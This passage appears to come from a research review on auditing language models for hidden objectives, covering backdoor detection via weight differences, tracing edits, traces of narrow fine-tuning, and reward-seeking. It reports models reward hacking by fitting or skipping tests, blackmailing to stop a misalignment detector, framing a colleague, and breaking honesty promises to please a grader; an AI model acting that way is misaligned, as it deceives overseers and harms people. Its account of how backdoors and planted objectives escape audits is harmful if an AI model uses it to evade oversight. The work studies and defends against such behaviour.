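Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent finds with it. To study this gap, they also measured whether each tool's output contained useful evidence when no agent had to decide how to use the tool.

Text completion is the clearest case. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had to write its own prompts for this tool, it never used the tool. Generated prompts reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent succeeded in only about 15% of audits of those behaviours when it wrote its own prompts. It also wasted prefilling by choosing opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

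A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these audits, it used questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it rarely considered otherwise. It found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's transcripts. Petri did help it find deference to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17.

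Steering the models toward honesty often made them admit to bad behaviours they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false confessions.

Even accurate evidence may not lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than inferring the behaviour from the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

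### Comparing the weights with the original

AuditBench includes no objectives implanted by weight editing, and there seems to be no published audit of one. But an auditor who has the model from before the edit has an advantage, since subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows exactly how the weights changed.

Any difference between two versions of a matrix, ΔW, is a sum of rank-one pieces:

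ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of each piece, in descending order. Each v is a direction in the matrix's input, and the matching u is the direction of that piece's contribution to the output. The v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME added a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). Its first singular value is about 1.65 and its second is 0. The input direction v₁ is about (0.24, 0.97), and the output direction u₁ is (0, 1). ROME's rank-one update always has exactly one nonzero singular value. A LoRA adapter of rank 64 can produce up to 64 in each matrix it modifies, and full fine-tuning can produce thousands.

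A large singular value shows that a change is strong in one direction. To find out what the change does, the auditor has to see which texts produce activations in that direction. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method for this and tested it on trained-in backdoors. For each layer, they subtracted the predecessor model's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection from those of the fine-tuned model. They kept the 20 strongest output directions from each difference, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

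As ordinary conversations come in, the method records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a new conversation if any of its tokens falls outside the range so far. Suppose n ordinary conversations arrive in random order. The chance that the last of them sets a new high or low for one direction is 2/n, so for t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about

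2t/n

With 1,280 directions and a million conversations, this is about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the detection method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the responses to prompts with the trigger. They think it did worse there because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary traffic. It worked much better when they repeated the experiment with other words.

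This shows that the strongest changes in the weights can reveal a backdoor when it is used, even if the auditor has no earlier examples of it. They don't help an auditor who never sees a conversation containing the trigger.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers from models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what the backdoor does, but doesn't have the training data. They could easily tell that something was odd about the models, but had trouble recovering the trigger. Trying out individual tokens often found the planted one, but many other tokens also got the models to comply with harmful requests. A standard gradient-based prompt search found other prompts that worked, but never the planted trigger. Measuring how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusal worked better, recovering the trigger 42%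 of the time.

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models respond to countless harmless cues, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and an auditor needs some way to tell these from a planted one. Zhong and Raghunathan's results are a partial counterexample, since auditors can use their method without knowing the purpose. They avoid many of the harmless cues by examining only what changed since the model's predecessor.

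Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the public chat versions of three models with their base versions. They ran a million conversations through each and had another model describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, while the other two did so in 26% and 6%. The habit is very superficial, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, nobody planted it to test auditors, so weight differences can reveal more than planted backdoors.

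The method can also miss what was in the training data. About 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were about politics, but none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### What is lost without the original?

Without the original weights, the auditor can only compute the singular values of the edited matrix, which combine the edit with everything the model had already learned. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix has singular values of about 2.64 and 0.99, and its stronger input direction is almost the same as the edit's because the original was the identity matrix, which has no strong directions of its own. A trained model's weight matrix already has strong directions, which may have nothing to do with the edit.

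Zhong and Raghunathan repeated part of their experiment without the weight differences, on five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. With the weight differences, they had flagged at least 99% of the responses to the trigger in every model. Without them, they flagged all of these responses in two models, but only 45% and 43% in two others and 7% in the fifth. They also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so the method did no better than chance in the fifth model.

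*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports that when ROME edits a single fact, the edited matrix alone can reveal a lot about the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest rank-one component of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with ROME's update. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the next few components matched the update better.

If the edit is mostly in the strongest pieces, removing them should bring back the old answer. The table shows how often it did.

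| | Strongest piece removed | Best result from removing up to 15 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% |

Removing 15 pieces from the edited Llama didn't reduce its scores on six general tests. But in Qwen the false answer still appeared in about a quarter of cases, and an auditor who doesn't know the original answer can't easily tell how well the removal worked. When a matrix contains several edits, a single piece may hold parts of more than one edit, according to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), so removing it could undo changes the auditor wants to keep.

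*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also tests a way to read out the false answer without knowing the prompt. The researchers inserted edited matrices into a model, gave it a fixed, meaningless input, and trained one layer so that the model would output the false answer, such as "Paris". After training on 600 edited matrices, the model produced the false answer for more than 88% of new edits, and for more than 85% when the edits involved kinds of relation absent from the training set. The method still depends on the original matrix, because each of the 600 examples was that matrix plus a different edit. An auditor who has only the suspect model would need to get such examples some other way.

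The same study offers a simpler check for whether a matrix has been edited at all. The check involves removing between 0 and 15 of the matrix's strongest pieces and counting how many different continuations the model gives for the same ordinary text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. Llama 3's averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. We can't tell from these averages how often an auditor would wrongly suspect an unedited matrix, or whether ordinary fine-tuning could produce a similar difference.

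### Checking facts one by one

An auditor may instead want to know whether a particular answer came from an edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The researchers gave edited models prompts about edited and unedited facts, worded differently from the edits. They recorded the last layer's activations and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones.

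Models edited with ROME gave unusually high probabilities to the edited answers, and a straight line could separate their activations for edited and unedited facts. This is unsurprising, given how ROME chooses its output vector. MEMIT's edits were somewhat less distinct, and no straight line could separate MEND's edits from unedited facts.

The classifier needed little training data and still worked on a different version of the same underlying model. An auditor could therefore edit one version, train the classifier on those edits, and apply it to a suspect version without knowing which of its facts someone had edited.

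But the auditor still has to supply the facts to check. Someone who suspects a false claim about a particular election can test it with a few prompts, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have a list of facts to test. The researchers also tested neither objectives nor facts implanted by fine-tuning.

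## Do results on planted objectives carry over to objectives acquired in ordinary training?

A tool that finds a planted objective may be good at finding objectives in general, or it may only detect marks that planting leaves behind. Researchers typically plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, in which most of the training data concern that behaviour, whereas ordinary training covers a vast range of topics and tasks. If narrow fine-tuning changes a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't, tests on planted objectives will give a wrong estimate of how well a tool finds acquired ones.

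### A trace on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. Twenty had false facts implanted with synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

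They ran each pair of models on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

where h_j is the residual stream at token j. They looked only at the first five tokens, where a text has barely established what it is about.

Even there, the differences pointed to the fine-tuning topic. The researchers used a technique called Patchscope to translate a difference into words. They inserted it into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a token and recorded what the model produced instead. On average, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. The researchers also added the difference to the activations while the model was writing. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving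 model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the answer identified roughly the right objective and a 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
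| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, with 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the differences, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and about 30 times better on the details. (The factor of 30 is so large mainly because the agent hardly ever got the details from chat.)

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model that leans towards baking on every input does as well as one that first checks the topic, because training never tests it on anything else. To check this, they took the fine-tuned model's activation and put back the original model's component along the trace:

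h_new = h_after − (d·(h_after − h_before))d

where d is the trace scaled to length one. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the lean was useful only in fine-tuning. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data penalizes a constant bias toward the topic, and it removed most of the trace. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten on the topic reduced the trace considerably. At one to one, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Mixing also weakened the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B.

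Broad training in the style of chat tuning left little or no trace, which is the most important finding for acquired dispositions. The trace of narrow training remained readable even when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base version, although that difference also includes everything the model learned in becoming a chatbot. An auditor using this method could therefore do very well on model organisms and still miss a disposition that came from the same training as everything else the model learned.

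### The same behaviour from different recipes

Some planted models might be easy to audit just because they show their behaviour very often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that different versions showed the same behaviour about equally often. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found large differences between training methods in AuditBench, but they hadn't matched their models in this way.

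The seven recipes included training on transcripts, training on synthetic documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In six recipes, the researchers trained a finished model further, with or without unrelated data. The seventh was closer to how a model might acquire a habit in ordinary training. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues changed part of its preference-training data and reran that stage.

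They also made 96 distilled models, each by training a clean model from the other family on conversations written by a model that already showed the behaviour. The table gives the average success rate of an investigator who used activation oracles and didn't know what to look for.

| How the model got the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training, averaged over the recipes | 41.1% |
| Changes to OLMo's own preference training | 10.8% |
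| Distillation from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a finished model given further DPO | 6.0% |
| Distillation from the altered preference training | 4.8% |

Distilled models averaged 16.3% overall. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data are stylistically odd, which makes the result easier to read. A distilled model learns from another model's normal answers and doesn't pick up this oddity.

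The ranking of the recipes varied. The altered preference training gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for all three behaviours, but the logit lens did relatively well on the version that preferred Italian food. Regenerating the submarine data by another method made that behaviour harder to read. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the order of the recipes, while shuffling the training examples made little difference.

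Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, though they altered only the preference stage. Their models have about a billion weights and the behaviours they planted are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a hidden objective. But the planting method can change a tool's score severalfold while the visible behaviour stays nearly the same, so a success rate from one method is a poor estimate of the rate for dispositions acquired in ordinary training.

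### Damage can hide a behaviour

Planted objectives may not always be too easy to read. Narrow training can damage a model in general, and some of the damage seems to make the planted behaviour harder to read (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026, *How to Train Your Model Organism*).

They re-examined 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had made. Two of the cake-baking models each showed their planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary chat. Across the 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), and on models with better ordinary chat (0.61). One possible reason is that damage to the usual relation between middle-layer activations and the output could make the lens's words meaningless without stopping the behaviour.

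A correlation among 19 models can't establish this. The models share three behaviours and a few recipes, so the choice of recipe could affect both general ability and legibility without either affecting the other. Wang and colleagues got somewhat better evidence from 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained each one with DPO to follow the same rule. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

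In their own models, the relationship can go the other way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of the resulting models with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Among models with the racial bias, the audit revealed more of the bias in those that answered medical questions more accurately (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40).

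Planting an objective can make a tool look better by leaving a trace of the topic, or worse by damaging the model. Both effects can occur together, and how much each matters may depend on the tool. Subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's success rate cannot correct for them.

The three groups also disagree about mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend it. When Szablewski and colleagues compared mixed and unmixed versions using activation oracles, mixing lowered the success rate in two cases, raised it in two and changed little in four. The disagreement may arise partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the false facts, and a weaker fact might leave less to detect.

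Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular reason to. In all six of their comparisons, mixing it in made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. Their medical models trained without chat data had almost no readable trace, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave one. The trace may not have formed because the training data included cases without the patient characteristic that triggers the bias. The model had to give the normal answer in those cases, so a constant lean towards the biased answer would have been wrong.

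They prefer to average the planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted

In a model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while lower values of q brought the model's medical accuracy and written reasoning closer to those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the tests. A model made this way is less damaged, but its bias still comes from narrow training, so it may differ in other ways from a bias acquired in ordinary training.

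### Tracing an acquired habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of an unplanned habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Later training on the model's own outputs could have reinforced the habit, and OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

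This account explains what caused an acquired disposition without locating it in the network. OpenAI had the training outputs and rewards, which outside auditors usually lack, and could search for a particular word, whereas a hidden objective might have no such word. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool discouraging mentions of goblins, which hides the habit without removing it.

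### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learn to reward hack in reinforcement learning can become misaligned much more broadly, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated this result.

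The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that AuditBench used, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing answers that fit only those tests. The researchers then looked for misbehaviour outside programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial regulations.

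Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these tests. A training prompt that described cheating as acceptable prevented most of the increase. (Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.) The researchers arranged for the model to cheat, but nobody gave it examples of blackmail or framing, so the broader misalignment is closer to an acquired disposition than the objectives in AuditBench are.

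Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model a favourable view of cheating beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and therefore compatible with good behaviour. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues' study of belief depth, the model seemed to accept this. It defended the idea when challenged and judged its own cheating more favourably.

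The belief didn't prevent misalignment. After reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents had combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. Some of the misalignment came from the documents themselves, because it appeared in the blackmail scenario before the model had learned to cheat. Excluding that scenario from the score didn't change the overall result.

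Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they tried to override an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. When they instead used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions, the models that later learned to cheat adopted those opinions.

A planted belief can pass tests that use direct questions, related tasks and debates, and still affect later training differently from a sincere belief of the same kind. An auditor therefore can't assume that a planted model and a natural one will change in the same way under further training, even if their ordinary behaviour matches.

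### Measuring reward-seeking

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that does what they want.

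They separated the two possibilities by training two copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the two preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task.

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
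|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. As far as we know, nobody tried to make them reward-seeking. Their tendency to follow the grader also grew on average across 14 coding tests, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

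The documents can have side effects without invalidating the comparison. In the early version, both sets made broken promises less common than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Effects that are the same in both copies cancel out when the copies are compared. But *Shallow Beliefs* shows that such documents can have unintended effects, and any that differed between the copies would not cancel out.

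This is some of the best evidence so far of a fairly broad disposition that nobody planted. It's still unclear whether the disposition amounts to a value. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and a model might take the grader's preferences into account on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The result also doesn't show how strong the tendency is in the public version of o3, which had further training.

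### Do auditing tools help with natural behaviours?

Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this censorship to test auditing methods in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The developers presumably wanted the censorship, but they didn't plant it for a study. The tests covered 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often answer these questions falsely but sometimes correctly.

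Having the model continue raw text outside the chat format was among the most effective ways to get true answers. The text described a censored AI system and an "Unbiased AI", and the model continued as the "Unbiased AI". Recovering planted documents probably explained part of this method's success in AuditBench, but the method therefore has other uses too. Showing the model examples of honest answers and fine-tuning it on honesty about other subjects also helped, though no method removed every false answer.

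A censored model could also judge which of its own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well with less computation. These results are encouraging for auditors who already know which subject to ask about, but they provide much less evidence about whether auditors can find an objective without knowing what it concerns.

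The results are worse in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which looked for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it, and after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

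Karvonen and colleagues used many such experiments to test interpretability tools. An agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Agents with these tools did no better than agents without them, even though tools of the same kinds had helped in tests on planted behaviours. The result held for two target models and for agents from three developers. An overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help either.

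The tools often found both the feature that the change would remove and the behaviour, but they almost never showed that one caused the other. The natural-language descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

This is a reason for caution about relying on tests with planted behaviours, but the tasks differ in more than the behaviour's origin. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour. Here the agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it, and the conversation alone gave it considerable evidence. Giving agents the same prediction task for planted behaviours would show how much of the failure comes from the task.

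Developers already use such tools on models with no planted objective. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and other methods in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company also had an automated system sample training transcripts and use features for reward hacking and deception. These methods can turn up real problems, but developers have no list of the model's true dispositions to compare the results with.

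Agreement between evaluators doesn't fully solve this problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that most evaluators in a later assessment came from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

### Why keep using planted models?

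Researchers know which objective they planted in a model, so they can check an audit's findings against it. Studies of natural behaviour need a substitute for this known answer, and the available substitutes limit what they can study. Casademunt and colleagues compared censored answers with facts from an uncensored model. Karvonen and colleagues changed the prompt and measured the effect. Both methods work for behaviours that researchers can already observe, but neither provides a complete list of a model's aims.

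Models with planted objectives can also support research on models that acquired theirs in ordinary training. Before applying their test to o3, Højmark and colleagues validated it on models with known objectives. They also tried it on versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat at programming. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat. These checks made it easier to interpret a large difference in o3.

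Most of the evidence against relying on planted models also comes from planted models. Szablewski and colleagues could show that legibility depends on the planting method only because they planted the same behaviour in several ways. They recommend testing each tool on models made with many methods, including distilled models, and matching how strongly the models show the behaviour. A tool that works on all of these may still fail on acquired objectives, but it's less likely to depend on an artifact of one method.

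### What may an auditor infer?

When a tool finds a planted objective, the auditor can infer that the tool detects that objective in that model when it is planted that way. It is harder to judge how reassured to be when the tool finds nothing in an ordinarily trained model.

Suppose the auditor thinks there's a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the tool never gives a false alarm. If the tool detects 41% of such objectives, the average for activation oracles on the trained models above, finding nothing lowers the probability to 37%. With a detection rate of 16%, the average for distilled models, the probability falls only to 46%, and with a rate of 5% it falls to 49%. Nobody knows the detection rate for acquired objectives, so a good score on planted ones can't justify a particular level of confidence in a clean result.

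Finding nothing at a site where editing works is still weaker evidence. Edits can work at sites that don't store the behaviour, so a successful edit gives the auditor little reason to expect a hidden objective there. Suppose again that there's a 50% chance of a hidden objective, and that such an objective would have a 10% chance of being detectable at this site. Even if a perfect tool finds nothing there, the probability of a hidden objective falls only to about 47%. To rule one out with more confidence, the auditor has to search other sites or test the model's behaviour.

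An auditor with an earlier version of the model may find that only one layer's weights have changed. Any difference in behaviour between the two versions under the same conditions must then come from those changes, and restoring the old weights would bring back the old behaviour. This pattern is also good evidence that somebody restricted the change, by editing the layer directly or by training it alone, because ordinary training changes weights throughout a network.

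The disposition may not be entirely in that layer, because a small change there can strengthen a tendency that depends on many other layers, as the rank-one adapters for emergent misalignment probably did. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal an objective they share. And because the person who made the change restricted it to that layer, the layer's position is weak evidence of where unrestricted training would put a similar disposition.

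Steering at a site may also change the behaviour. If it does, the auditor can conclude that later layers respond to the added vector in a way that affects the behaviour. This doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction, as Wang and Veitch's edits at random attention heads showed.

The evidence that steering provides depends on where the vector came from. A vector that the auditor optimised to produce flattery shows that something at that site can produce flattery. Minder and colleagues steered with the activation differences between a model before and after fine-tuning, so the resulting text is evidence of what the fine-tuning changed. The auditor can test whether the model relies on a direction by removing it during normal operation, as Drake and Eberstadt did with their misalignment direction. The auditor would still need earlier versions of the model to learn whether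 training created the direction.
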